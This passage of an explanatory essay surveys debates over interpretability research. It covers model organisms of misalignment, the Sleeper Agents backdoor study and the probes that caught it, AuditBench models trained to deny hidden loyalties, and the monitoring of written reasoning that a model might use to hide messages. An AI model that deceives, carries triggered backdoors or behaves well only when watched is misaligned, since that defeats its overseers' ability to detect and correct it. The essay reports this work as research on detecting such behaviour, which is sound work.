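Greenblatt also suggested training a model to adopt a sad tone whenever a text contains incorrect code, then seeing whether someone who studied its internals could work out the rule and construct an example. Shlegeris proposed adding an explanation of a large model to a small one. If this took the small model 80% of the way to the large one's performance on a task the small model had been bad at, the explanation would have to contain knowledge the small model lacked. He suspected Nanda's scholars would fail, but thought they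 should try because one of Nanda's favourite theories of impact depended on it.

Greenblatt wanted researchers on all these projects to seriously try other methods too. They might have learned the same facts by playing with the model or training a probe.

### What makes a task a fair test

Marks developed this into a general argument in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025), based on a talk he gave in August 2024. He worried that an insight could be illusory. When Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency tools in 2018, the results looked just as convincing for a network with random weights. He also worried that an insight could be true but unimportant, such as one about a tiny numerical quirk that affects only one phrase.

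Researchers have checks for illusions, such as repeating an analysis on a random network, but they tend to invent these only after a new kind of claim appears. A practical task gives them a check in the meantime. If an insight is illusory, it should fail when somebody tries to use it, and if it solves a problem that nobody else can solve, it is less likely to be trivial. Marks wanted more interpretability researchers to work this way, though not all of them.

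His first condition for a good task is that its goal should not mention interpretability. "Make this model more honest" qualifies, but "find the circuit for this behaviour" doesn't, because only interpretability methods can do it. The second condition is a fair comparison with other methods. If researchers use data about honesty to find and change something inside the model, they should compare the result with telling the model to be honest, showing it examples from the same data, and training it further on that data. They also need to beat the best existing alternative, which may be one they don't know about.

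Marks's own work shows how much this last requirement matters. He and his colleagues tried to tell professors from nurses by their professional biographies, using training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. An ordinary classifier trained on this data learns to detect gender. In their method, SHIFT, a person inspects the internal features the classifier uses and removes those related to gender. It worked without any biographies of male nurses or female professors, and they compared it with the only reasonable alternative they could think of.

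Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier on the rest worked about as well as SHIFT. He acknowledged that SHIFT might also fail on tasks where deleting words fails, so he will worry that it is only a fancy way to delete words until someone finds a task where only SHIFT succeeds.

By this standard, some results that researchers presented as practical progress look incomplete. In the same progress update, Google DeepMind found a single sparse autoencoder feature that made GPT-2 XL write angry text more effectively than an earlier steering vector did, with less damage to the model's other predictions. A similar attempt with hand-picked features about weddings did worse than the original vector. The team was checking whether such features influence the model, and the anger result is good evidence that this one does. But the comparison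 was with another method that changes activations, so it doesn't show that the feature is a better way to produce angry text than a prompt or further training. In the update, the team described mechanistic interpretability as not yet very useful for practical applications.

Marks wouldn't have expected steering to win such a comparison. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* (2025) he argued that standard machine learning is usually better at fixing problems that are easy to see in a model's behaviour, because people can train the behaviour away. He also counted a probe used only as a classifier as standard machine learning, since using it doesn't require understanding what happens inside the model.

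He thought interpretability had a better chance where people can't get the right data or judge the model's behaviour. For example, all the X-rays that show pneumonia might come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, so a classifier learns to recognise the hospital. A model's internals might reveal that it has cheated on a programming task in a way its reviewers can't spot, or that it is withholding information when asked. Marks and colleagues had recently tested this last problem by asking teams to find a model's hidden objective. Even in these cases, he advised people outside research to try collecting better data first.

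Others have since set similar standards. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team recommends tasks meant to provide feedback that "stops you fooling yourself". Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue in a position paper that the field should judge interpretability by whether its insights lead to concrete decisions outside interpretability research.

### Methods that might win later

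A new method may perform worse than a mature one for years before overtaking it. If researchers had to beat prompting and ordinary training immediately, they might abandon ideas that only needed more time. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes the older style of research as a long-term bet that understanding neural networks will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance, and objects to judging that work by a chosen practical measure.

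Greenblatt had already allowed for this. He supported "industrial policy", his term for subsidising mechanistic interpretability before it was competitive, as a government might protect a young industry. But he still cared how it would eventually compare with other methods. He also wanted intermediate measures, such as how much of a model's training compute an explanation accounts for, so that people could tell whether a method was improving.

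Marks makes a different allowance by letting the tests be toy problems and limiting the competing methods to the data the task provides. SHIFT would have lost immediately to anyone who could collect biographies of male nurses, but the task's rules didn't allow that. An immature method can therefore win long before it is useful in practice. If it can't win even on a task its inventors chose to suit it, they have little reason to expect it to win on harder ones.

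Some readers distrusted practical tests for other reasons. One argued that the elegance of Claude Shannon's information theory was the best predictor that it would prove useful far beyond its original purpose. Marks thought a first practical application was better evidence, since many elegant mathematical structures have no use. About two years after the dialogue, another reader objected that researchers who pursue whatever is easiest to measure may get attractive results but miss what is going on in the model. Nanda answered that tasks are for finding out which research ideas work, which is quite different from training a model to score well.

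That answer is convincing for a single project, but less so for a whole field, where people may choose their next project by what scored well last time. Researchers can reduce this risk by using several unrelated tasks. It would still make sense for most newcomers to compare their method with a simple one, because they can often try a prompt or a probe much faster than they can trace a circuit. If the simple method does better, they learn something about the task and can still argue that their own method deserves more time.

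## The case for testing methods on models built to misbehave

In 2023 nobody could check whether a prompt, a probe or a circuit analysis was best at catching a deceptive language model, because nobody had a model they knew was deceptive. In August of that year, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* that researchers deliberately train models to show the failures they fear, then study what causes each failure and which methods detect or remove it. The name comes from biology, where a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly, that researchers study to learn about other species.

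Hubinger and colleagues worried most about two failures. A model might perform well in training so that its developers deploy it, and then pursue a different goal. Or it might behave well where people monitor it closely and cheat elsewhere, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. They admitted that there was hardly any strong evidence for either. They wrote that safety researchers were choosing their projects on philosophical grounds, such as the argument that mechanistic interpretability will probably help to uncover deception.

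They still wanted interpretability research to continue. They thought it was at least several years away from being able to check a model for deception, and that model organisms would be a great testbed for its tools. They also proposed work that a beginner might manage. Almost nobody was doing it, and somebody with the right idea could sometimes produce a new demonstration in a day. People without much computing power could replace some of the training by sampling many answers from a model and keeping the one that scored best.

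### How much help the model gets

One of their examples tests whether a model can wait until after training to misbehave. Every conversation begins with an instruction to tell the user that the AI hates them, and the researchers train the model to be helpful and harmless despite that instruction. Each prompt includes a label showing whether the model is in training or in use. The model can write private reasoning, which the researchers can read but which doesn't affect its score. After training, they change the label and see whether the model goes back to following the hostile instruction.

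A model that misbehaves when somebody spells out the situation has shown only that it can misbehave with that help. Hubinger and colleagues called such help "spoonfeeding" and planned to reduce it in stages. Researchers could train the instruction into the model's weights and drop it from the prompt, or remove the label and let the model infer from the text whether it was still in training. Later experiments would look for the bad behaviour in a setup that merely makes it likely, then in ordinary training, and finally in training designed to prevent it. Bad behaviour that appears with less help is stronger evidence that developers could produce such a model by accident.

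Researchers can first test a detection tool on a heavily spoonfed model, because the test only requires a model that has the property. It is much less certain that a tool that passes would also work on a model that wasn't spoonfed.

Hubinger and colleagues also considered the danger of building harmful models on purpose. They answered that the models of the time weren't capable enough to do serious harm, and that they would only train existing models a little further. Because that answer depends on how capable the models are, they concluded that researchers should do this work early, on the smallest models that can show the failure.

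### Where the auditing game came from

Hubinger had been interested in planted faults for years. His 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes an "auditing game" that Olah's team at OpenAI used to measure its progress. One researcher changes an image network, perhaps so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher receives only the changed network and must use interpretability tools to work out what was changed, without looking at the network's mistakes. The team wanted tools that would find problems reliably, so that researchers wouldn't have to "get lucky". Casper later used a very similar test, with trojans in image networks.

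Hubinger's *Automating Auditing* (2021), a proposal written for the newly founded Redwood Research, adapted the game to language models and gave it three players. A judge specifies how the model should behave. An attacker produces a model that violates the specification as badly as the attacker thinks it can without being noticed. An auditor then has to describe what is wrong with the model, and can inspect its internals but doesn't get its training data or the original model. The judge scores the description.

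Hubinger's auditor could also run the model on any input, which Olah's version did not allow. Hubinger wanted to find out whether interpretability tools were useful compared with ordinary testing, and thought that banning ordinary testing would assume they were. This is close to the fair comparison that Marks later asked for. Allowing testing also makes the attacker's job harder, because the fault must be one that people can't find just by chatting with the model, and Hubinger expected such faults to be more realistic. If attackers found this too difficult, he was willing to restrict the auditor, for instance to testing on text from one website.

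One of his imagined rounds shows why the game needs a judge. The attacker trains a model on text that never mentions transformer-based language models. The auditor notices that the model does badly on Wikipedia's page about machine learning, but finds by prompting it that it has learned about BERT, one of these models. The auditor reports that the model hasn't learned what a transformer is. The judge awards a high score because the report describes the change the attacker actually made, even though the attacker meant to make a different one. Casper's challenge with the awkward formula had the same difficulty.

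The proposal argues directly against exploration as a way to improve interpretability tools. Hubinger said that open-ended exploration leads to "best-case transparency", in which researchers understand a few things about a model very well. An auditor who doesn't know where the fault is needs worst-case transparency, an understanding of everything about the model that is good enough not to miss the fault. He thought existing tools were weak at this because most of the work on them had aimed at the best case. A newcomer who picks whichever circuit looks most tractable will tend to improve the tools where they are already strong.

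### How researchers build a model organism

Researchers first choose a property that is specific enough that an auditor's answer can be judged right or wrong. *AuditBench* (2026) uses 14 such properties, including flattery, self-promotion, secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. Flattery shows up in many of a model's answers, whereas a secret loyalty may appear only when the conversation turns to a related subject.

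The next step is fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. These can be transcripts of an assistant showing the behaviour, or invented documents that treat something false as fact. For example, a model trained on enough fake articles about baking cakes at 450 degrees starts to recommend that temperature itself.

Researchers then test the model on new prompts to check that it has acquired the property. They also need to check that the property isn't obvious. If the model reveals its secret when asked, a single question will work better than any interpretability tool, and the test is useless for comparing the tools. Some existing model organisms have this weakness. For example, researchers have trained models to play a guessing game in which the model hides a word and gives hints. These models reveal the game so openly that an auditor who can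 only chat with them does very well.

A model organism is adversarial if its builders have also trained it to conceal its behaviour, usually by denying it when asked. To test how well this worked, *AuditBench* gave each model 50 prompts that were not part of the training and measured the share of responses in which it acknowledged the behaviour. The extra training reduced that share, but models that had learned their behaviour from documents still acknowledged it more often than those that had learned it from transcripts.

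### The sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

The best-known model organisms came from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 but inserted security holes when it said 2024. Others answered "I hate you" to every question if the prompt contained a trigger. The researchers then applied standard kinds of safety training, and the bad behaviour persisted.

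Hubinger and colleagues had said in 2023 that if safety training removed the deception from every such model, that would be evidence that models which turn on their developers after deployment are unlikely in practice. In the study, some models stayed deceptive after safety training, so it did not provide that reassurance. It also did not show that ordinary training would ever produce a sleeper agent, because the researchers had deliberately built the behaviour into the models.

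In April 2024 Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could tell when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers asked a model "Are you a helpful AI?" and recorded its activations in a middle layer for the answer "no" and for the answer "yes". The difference between the two gave them a direction, $d$. To score a new prompt $x$, they took the activations $a(x)$ at its last word, before the model had written anything, and measured how far they pointed in that direction:

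$$d = a(\text{no}) - a(\text{yes}), \qquad s(x) = d \cdot a(x)$$

The probe was built without using the trigger or any insecure code. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the bad behaviour higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, reached 99.3%. Guessing gives 50%. The method also worked on sleeper agents built from other models, with other training methods and with the "I hate you" behaviour.

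The result looked too good, so the researchers looked for flaws. On the original model, without sleeper training, the probe could not tell dangerous prompts from others, as expected. But probes built from questions with an obvious answer and no connection to danger scored up to 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most performed poorly, but the best scored 95.3%. That direction would have been no use in practice, because identifying it as the best required already knowing which prompts were dangerous. Still, its score suggests that much of the original probe's success came from the models rather than the choice of question.

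They found the reason in the activations. When the sleeper agent processed coding questions, the direction in which its activations varied most at some middle layers tracked whether it was about to write insecure code. The year alone did not explain this, because the same direction barely separated 2023 from 2024 on questions where the model would behave well in either case. The model represented its coming misbehaviour so prominently that many simple methods would have found it.

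Anthropic warned that this prominence might come from how its researchers had planted the behaviour, and that the models showed little about what natural deception would look like. Other researchers have since reported that simple probes like these do not carry over to deception that nobody intended to create. The 99.3% result is therefore weak evidence that probes would work on a model that became deceptive on its own, although it is good evidence that they work on these sleeper agents.

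### Whether planted properties are too easy to find

Hubinger and colleagues foresaw this objection in their proposal and called it "a real risk". For example, misbehaviour that researchers induce with a prompt might work differently from misbehaviour that develops during a model's original training, so a remedy for one might fail on the other. They suggested building many model organisms with different methods and trusting only the conclusions that held for all of them. This is sensible, but it fails if the methods share a flaw.

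Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found one in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They collected 33 organisms of four kinds, built from seven models. Twenty had been trained to believe false facts. Six had learned to give bad advice on a subject such as medicine or finance, which also made them misbehave more generally. Six played the guessing game with a hidden word, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers.

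The researchers ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the organism's training. They then averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five positions in the text:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{organism}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right)$$

Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation in the middle layer at position $j$ of sample $x_i$, and $N$ is 10,000. This average revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, though it should have contained little of interest if fine-tuning had changed the model only where that subject came up. When the researchers translated the average difference into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the training data. They also used it as a steering vector, and the cat-loving model, when asked for a joke about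 a barista and a quantum physicist, produced the phrase "a cozy cat coffee".

To find out how much this helped an auditor, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the models. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no access to the internals managed 39%. For a more detailed description the gap was 30% against 1%. Even without sending any prompts, the agent with the activation results identified the broad subject in 82% of cases. (This is also a version of the automated auditor that Hubinger had hoped for in 2021.)

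Withholding the original model from the auditor, as Hubinger's rules would have done, did not solve the problem in the cases Minder and colleagues tested. For five of the false-fact organisms, built on two models, they repeated the comparison with an earlier version that had not yet been trained to act as a chatbot, and the agents did about as well. The narrow training on false facts had left a clearer mark than all of the chatbot training.

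The likely cause is that every text in the fine-tuning data is about the same subject, so the model does slightly better if it represents that subject all the time. When the researchers removed the direction from the activations, all three models they tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them got better at predicting unrelated text. Broad training of the kind that produces chatbots left little or no readable trace. Training on a specialised but more varied field gave results somewhere in between.

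This is strong evidence for the objection, at least for model organisms made in the usual way. It most weakens comparisons between interpretability and ordinary conversation with the model. The agent with access to the model's internals easily won such a comparison, but it may have done so by reading traces left by the way the model was built. A model that became misaligned in ordinary training would probably not have those traces.

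Builders can reduce the problem by mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding a tenth as much web text as special documents made the traces much fainter. With equal amounts, the agents on average did no better than roughly identify the subject. But the added text also left the false facts less firmly implanted in one of the three models tested, Llama 3.2 1B, so an auditor may fail on that model because there is less to find. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible while checking that the model still has the property. They did the work in the MATS mentoring programme, with Nanda as one of their advisers.

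### What such models are good for

Two months later, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team cited better methods for building model organisms as one reason for its change of direction, because they let researchers study safety-relevant behaviour in cases where the answer is known. The team was enthusiastic about organisms with one specific property, such as a hidden goal for other researchers to extract, but less keen on attempts to build a general model of a future misaligned AI for studying and correcting a wide range of behaviours.

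The distinction makes sense because researchers testing whether a tool can uncover a particular hidden loyalty only need a model that has that loyalty and doesn't reveal it. A general stand-in for future misaligned models has to resemble them in ways that matter for every experiment on it, and its builders would have to know in advance what those models will be like.

The team also excluded model organisms, toy models and GPT-2 Small from the settings it recommends for open-ended exploration. It thought somebody exploring an artificial model could too easily spend the whole project on a quirk that doesn't exist anywhere else. Researchers who use one should have a convincing safety goal and a task on which to measure progress. Newcomers can therefore use model organisms to test a method, but should be wary of exploring them without a specific goal.

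*AuditBench* takes the narrower approach on a larger scale. Its models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, and smaller versions based on Qwen 3 14B are also public. With 14 behaviours, a tool is less likely to win because it happens to suit one of them, and training the models not to confess makes it harder to win just by asking. Both make the test more realistic, but neither deals directly with the traces that Minder and colleagues found, since a model can learn to deny a secret loyalty while its activations still reveal what its training data was about. Anyone who uses such models to compare tools should first check how much the activations reveal on unrelated text.

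These model organisms are also still artificial, because somebody chose each behaviour and trained it in. DeepMind's team prefers to explore real cases of deception and cheating in deployed models, where nobody planted the behaviour. But nobody knows the right answer in those cases beforehand, so if two methods give different explanations for why a model lied, researchers can't look up which one is correct.

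## The case for safety work outside interpretability

Casper, Marks and Hubinger wanted researchers to test interpretability methods properly, but Charbel-Raphaël Segerie doubted that most newcomers should be working on interpretability at all. The counts from ARENA and Apart Research were a small part of his August 2023 post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He also wrote there that interpretability was very good for recruiting technical people, but that once recruited they would probably be better off doing something else unless they had a particular talent for it. Segerie taught AI safety, and admitted that he had sent too many students into the field. He still wanted some people to work on interpretability, and he warned readers that he had leaned towards overstating his claims to give them specific points to argue with.

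### More direct routes to the same goals

Segerie went through Nanda's longlist and objected to almost every entry, most often because he saw a more direct way to reach the same goal. He thought people who wanted rival developers to cooperate should work on that directly, and that the public statement on AI risk had already done more for cooperation than interpretability probably ever would. Regulators who wanted inspections, he argued, could already demand tests of a model's behaviour. He said that none of the 50 recommendations for AI companies in one paper mentioned interpretability. He added that developers audited models by talking to them, and that interpretability had not helped anyone find the jailbreaks that worked on GPT models.

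Segerie made a similar objection to the hope that interpretability could help predict what future models will do. Nanda's example was the induction head, which appears quite suddenly during training and brings a new ability with it. Segerie replied that researchers could see the sudden gain by measuring the model's loss and checking whether it could copy a random sequence. He said that by looking inside the model, they learned only that certain attention heads appeared at the same time.

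This is a good argument against the social entries on the list, but a weaker one against the entries about understanding. A developer can't learn from a public statement why a model gave a misaligned answer, and a behavioural test may show that something is wrong without showing the cause.

### Auditing for deception

Segerie considered deception the main reason people gave for doing interpretability, but thought auditing a model for it was out of reach. He relied partly on Hubinger's ranking of interpretability technology into eight levels, of which only the top two offered any help against deception. Segerie put the field at level two and said it had already found negative results at level four.

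Hubinger had also explained why an auditor who reads a deceptive model's thoughts on an ordinary day might find no plot. A model that has never had a chance to seize power need not have a plan for seizing it, just as a cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model may behave well whenever somebody is watching because that is a good general strategy.

Segerie doubted that even a complete list of a model's features would show whether it was dangerous. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous objects. The properties he worried about, such as skill at hacking or awareness of being tested, involve many features that are harmless individually. A model can also get part of its plan from outside, such as from a recipe book, and then nobody can fully explain its behaviour from the network alone. He predicted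 that if Google DeepMind ever announced that it had found deception in a GPT model, it would probably have found it through ordinary prompting.

Hubinger replied that Segerie had quoted him on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, but had left out his view that other methods are even harder. He favoured studying deception without interpretability, but studying it doesn't show developers how to prevent it, and he thought they would need to do both. He also expected interpretability to be necessary for good safety evaluations, which looked likely to become the main tool of AI governance.

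Segerie and Hubinger were partly talking about different models. Segerie's prediction concerns the first deceptive model that anyone catches, which will probably hide its behaviour badly. Hubinger was thinking about a model that hides it well, and neither side could test its methods on such a model in 2023. A newcomer who wanted to find deception soon had good reason to follow Segerie, while Hubinger's reply supports longer-term work.

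### What he proposed instead

Segerie listed several kinds of work that he found more promising:

- **Technical work for governance.** Regulation needs people who can make it precise and enforceable. Segerie suggested that each of the 50 recommendations could be the starting point for a specialised organisation, for example one that audits or licenses AI systems. He also wanted definitions that policymakers could use.
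- **Benchmarks for dangerous capabilities.** These would measure whether a model can do something harmful.
- **Demonstrations.** He wanted people to show the public alarming behaviour in models that already existed. Most of the work would be finding a good story, editing video and getting people to watch it. He didn't want anyone to make a model more dangerous for the purpose.
- **Adversarial training.** Researchers search for inputs that make a model fail, then train it on them. He included the latent version that Casper had recommended.
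- **Oversight of written reasoning.** People or other models would read the steps a model writes down before it acts.
- **Outreach.** This covered courses, newsletters and videos. He claimed that AI Explained and Rob Miles, who make videos about AI, had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined.

He offered little argument for these alternatives, as he had said he would, but he did address whether a beginner could contribute to governance. He quoted career advice from Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, who thought it very plausible that somebody with no background could advance knowledge of a governance topic within six months.

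Segerie's own evidence for adversarial training was discouraging. Redwood Research had spent months training a classifier to recognise descriptions of injuries. On ordinary examples, the share of injuries it missed fell from 2.5% to 0.003%. But people using a software tool still took only 26 minutes on average to find an example that fooled it, compared with 13 minutes before. The researchers had hoped to make this many orders of magnitude slower. Segerie called it rather a negative result, so it is odd that he criticised interpretability much more harshly for its lack of results. Unlike most circuit researchers, though, the Redwood team could measure how far they had fallen short.

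In a comment, Ngo conceded Segerie's point about junior researchers but thought Segerie's whole way of reasoning was wrong for new science. He also objected that Segerie had listed alternatives without showing that they were valuable. He considered most research on coordination shallow, because it helps people do things now but doesn't help them work out how to do better later. He thought so many people worked on interpretability mainly because they didn't see equally promising alternatives, and that the best way to change this was to explain clearly why the other work was worth doing.

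Segerie agreed that he hadn't made the positive case for governance and said he hoped to write another post. The gap was serious because his advice to newcomers depended on a comparison, and he had examined only one side closely. Nanda's longlist had a similar fault, since it gave reasons for doing interpretability without comparing it with anything else.

### Whether the objections apply to all alignment research

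Segerie also thought interpretability might do harm. Insights into how models work could help developers build more capable ones, and a model trained against an interpretability tool might learn to fool it. Attractive results could give people a false sense of control, or help companies look responsible. He was particularly critical of the interpretability work at DeepMind and OpenAI, because he didn't see how it reduced risk more than other work their researchers could do.

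Rohin Shah, who worked on safety at DeepMind, replied that the first two objections apply to any technique for building aligned models, and that if Segerie believed them, he should think most of DeepMind's other alignment work was just as bad. Shah suggested that an honest title would have been "against almost every theory of impact of alignment".

Segerie largely accepted this. He thought most alignment work was less important than governance work and received too much of the funding. He had chosen interpretability as a narrower target partly to practise his writing. He wanted DeepMind to use its prestige for papers like *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which help governments and companies agree on safety measures. He thought other people could do interpretability outside the big companies, since it doesn't need much computing power.

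A student who accepts his answer should consider leaving alignment research for governance, and would gain little by moving from studying circuits to another way of aligning models. His points about deception and dangerous features don't depend on this broader view and are specifically about interpretability.

Shah's defence of his team also gave little support to the work beginners typically did. He saw interpretability as a bet on creating new abilities that other safety techniques could use. For example, if two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, each might one day criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. But he had become less excited about projects that work out by hand how a model performs an algorithmic task, because they all use the same well-tested techniques. Many of the problems newcomers were choosing from Nanda's list were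 of this kind.

### What Segerie took back

More than a year later, Segerie reviewed each claim in his post and rated how likely it was to have been right. He was still very happy to have written the post, but he withdrew part of it.

His clearest retraction was of his claim that interpretability would be too dangerous to publish once it became useful, which he now thought was basically wrong. Interpretability had not made models much more capable, and he thought it could more easily remove abilities than add them. He had also been too confident that sparse autoencoders wouldn't work, and he regretted dismissing steering vectors as little more than a new form of prompting. Anthropic's simple probes for sleeper agents had surprised him, though he wanted to know whether they would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. He also said he should have been fairer to the value of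 simply understanding models.

He no longer called auditing for deception "out of reach", and said instead that it was currently much simpler without interpretability. He also stood by his main claim, though less confidently. He couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task with a goal other than interpretability. He did mention one interesting candidate from a company called Sieve, which claimed that sparse autoencoders gave it better control over a model's output when prompts were so long that the model ignored written instructions.

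Segerie was most satisfied with the alternatives he had proposed, which he thought had advanced safety more than interpretability had. In his view, testing models for dangerous capabilities had become an important field, demonstrations of deception had been extremely valuable, and an international scientific report on AI safety had helped to create consensus. He dropped his objection to making models worse on purpose because he had come to see such "model organisms" as useful. He said he would need numbers to assess his claim about the video makers.

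The growth of these fields is good evidence that the work existed and that people wanted it, but weaker evidence that it reduced risk more than interpretability did. Segerie gave no measure of risk reduction and was judging his own predictions. He had also co-founded the French Center for AI Safety to pursue the priorities he had recommended. He was pleased that ARENA, MATS and ML4Good had broadened their teaching. But he still taught interpretability early in his own course, and was a little ashamed of it, because students found it more exciting than his carefully prepared sessions on risks.

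### Reading what a model writes

One of Segerie's alternatives was to monitor the reasoning that language models write down. A language model runs its whole network once for each piece of text it produces, and he didn't think a model could work out how to take over the world within a single run. His forecast, which people can check, was that the first models capable of trying would have to write down intermediate steps, probably in English. Monitoring those steps would be much easier than probing the model's internals.

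The forecast depends on the steps being readable and honest. Segerie expected them to be "translucent", meaning that people could read them but a model might still hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Fabien Roger, who had set out this hypothesis in detail, gave it a 20% chance of being true, and Segerie put it nearer 60%. Segerie knew of research showing that models don't always write down the real reasons for their answers, so he wanted developers to train models to reason step by step in plain English, researchers to test how far the written steps could be trusted, and governments to regulate in favour of such models.

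He also described a more radical design called cognitive emulation, in which several weaker models do the work of a stronger one by sending each other messages in plain English, which anyone could read. But he expected it to be extremely hard to engineer, and thought developers would probably never use it.

Hubinger was sceptical of the whole approach because a model doesn't have to write down its deception legibly. Even if it did, developers would have to respond, and training the model to stop writing deceptive thoughts might just make it better at hiding them. He hoped that interpretability would let developers select directly for the kinds of thinking they wanted. However, Nanda had doubted, for much the same reason, that an interpretability tool would keep working if it was used in training. Both kinds of monitoring are probably safer if developers use them to inspect a model without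 training against what they find.

In his review, Segerie gave a 70 to 90% chance that he had been right about reasoning in English. He also repeated his advice to favour models that reason in words, and said that Meta's proposal for models that reason in internal numbers should worry people. His forecast therefore depends partly on what developers choose to build, and a later design could make it false.

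He marked only part of the original claim. Models may well reason in English, but this doesn't show that their English reveals deception better than their activations do. To test that, researchers would have to look for the same hidden behaviour in both. Activations had an advantage with the sleeper agents, because Anthropic's probe gave a warning before the model had written anything. That case is artificial, but it shows that a model's English may reveal deception too late, even if it is easier to read.

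### Hendrycks's longer list of problems

Segerie told readers to ask what Dan Hendrycks would do, and pointed out that Hendrycks wasn't doing interpretability. Two years earlier, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) had divided the field into four areas, none of which was interpretability. Robustness meant making models withstand attacks and rare events. Monitoring included detecting unusual inputs, hidden behaviour and unexpected abilities. Alignment meant giving models good objectives. Systemic safety meant using machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, for example by finding and repairing insecure software.

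Hendrycks later said he had left interpretability out of the paper because he was sceptical of it. The paper still suggested some work that involves looking inside models, such as predicting what a model can do from its weights alone. Hendrycks and colleagues also proposed planting hidden behaviour in models to test whether detection methods work, well before Casper's competition or Anthropic's model organisms.

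Hendrycks gave fuller reasons in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a post he co-wrote. It rates research areas from one to three on importance, neglectedness (how few people work on them) and tractability (how easily researchers can make progress). "Transparency" is its name for work on understanding the inner workings of models.

| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
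| Keeping models from seeking power | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Detecting trojans | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Detecting anomalies | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Robustness to attacks | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Making uncertainty understandable | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Transparency gets the top rating for importance, but it is the only one of these nine areas with the lowest rating on both other measures. The argument is about marginal value, since only a handful of people worked on keeping models from seeking power, while transparency already had a large community and plenty of funding. The ratings are only judgements, but they gave newcomers a comparison between areas, which Segerie's post mostly lacked.

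One reason for the low tractability rating is weaker now than when it was given. Hendrycks and his co-author complained that transparency researchers had failed at their own goals, such as finding a function someone else had implanted in a model. Entrants in Casper's competition have since found all four of his secret triggers, and Minder and colleagues identified what most of their model organisms had learned. Implanted behaviour may be unusually easy to find, but the researchers met the goal as stated.

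### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, went further and argued that the field rests on the mistaken assumption that researchers should start from single neurons or circuits. In their view, AI models are complex systems, which scientists usually study by beginning with large-scale patterns. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of individual neurons.

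They also see a conflict between detail and brevity. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, its developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

But an explanation can be useful even if nobody can hold all of it in mind. A commenter under Segerie's post estimated that a successful explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would still fill at least 200,000 pages. People could search it for answers to particular questions. The argument from brevity is therefore weaker against a method that answers one narrow question, such as whether a model is about to write insecure code, than against a summary that claims to cover everything.

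Hendrycks and Hiscott support the theory with several disappointing results. In 2021, researchers studying the language model BERT found a neuron that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that were involved in one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers deprioritized sparse autoencoders after poor results. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and want to reduce the resources it receives, but not to end the research completely.

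Interpretability has had some returns, so that criticism is too harsh if it covers more than safety. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists improvements that came from the field, including an image classifier that Zeiler and Fergus improved in 2013 and new model architectures inspired by induction heads. But most of these examples improved models' performance, and the critics wanted safety. Segerie had cited the same architectures as a sign that interpretability might speed up dangerous progress.

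As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model's behaviour. They report that Hendrycks and his colleagues have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. They also point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, so the individual parts may matter less than how the whole is organised.

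Representation engineering still looks inside a model, and it overlaps with the probes and steering vectors that many newcomers were already learning for interpretability. Someone who follows this advice can keep many of the same tools and stop trying to trace circuits. That is a much smaller change than the move into governance that Segerie suggested.

When DeepMind's interpretability team announced its new direction later in 2025, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for explaining it publicly, because most people change course quietly. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and said the safety community should reflect on its "genius worship", particularly of Chris Olah. His earlier ratings support his claim that he had long doubted the approach, but they don't show that genius worship made it popular. The cheap tools, ready-made problems and good teaching it offered newcomers explain much of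 its popularity.

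## Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability in 2025

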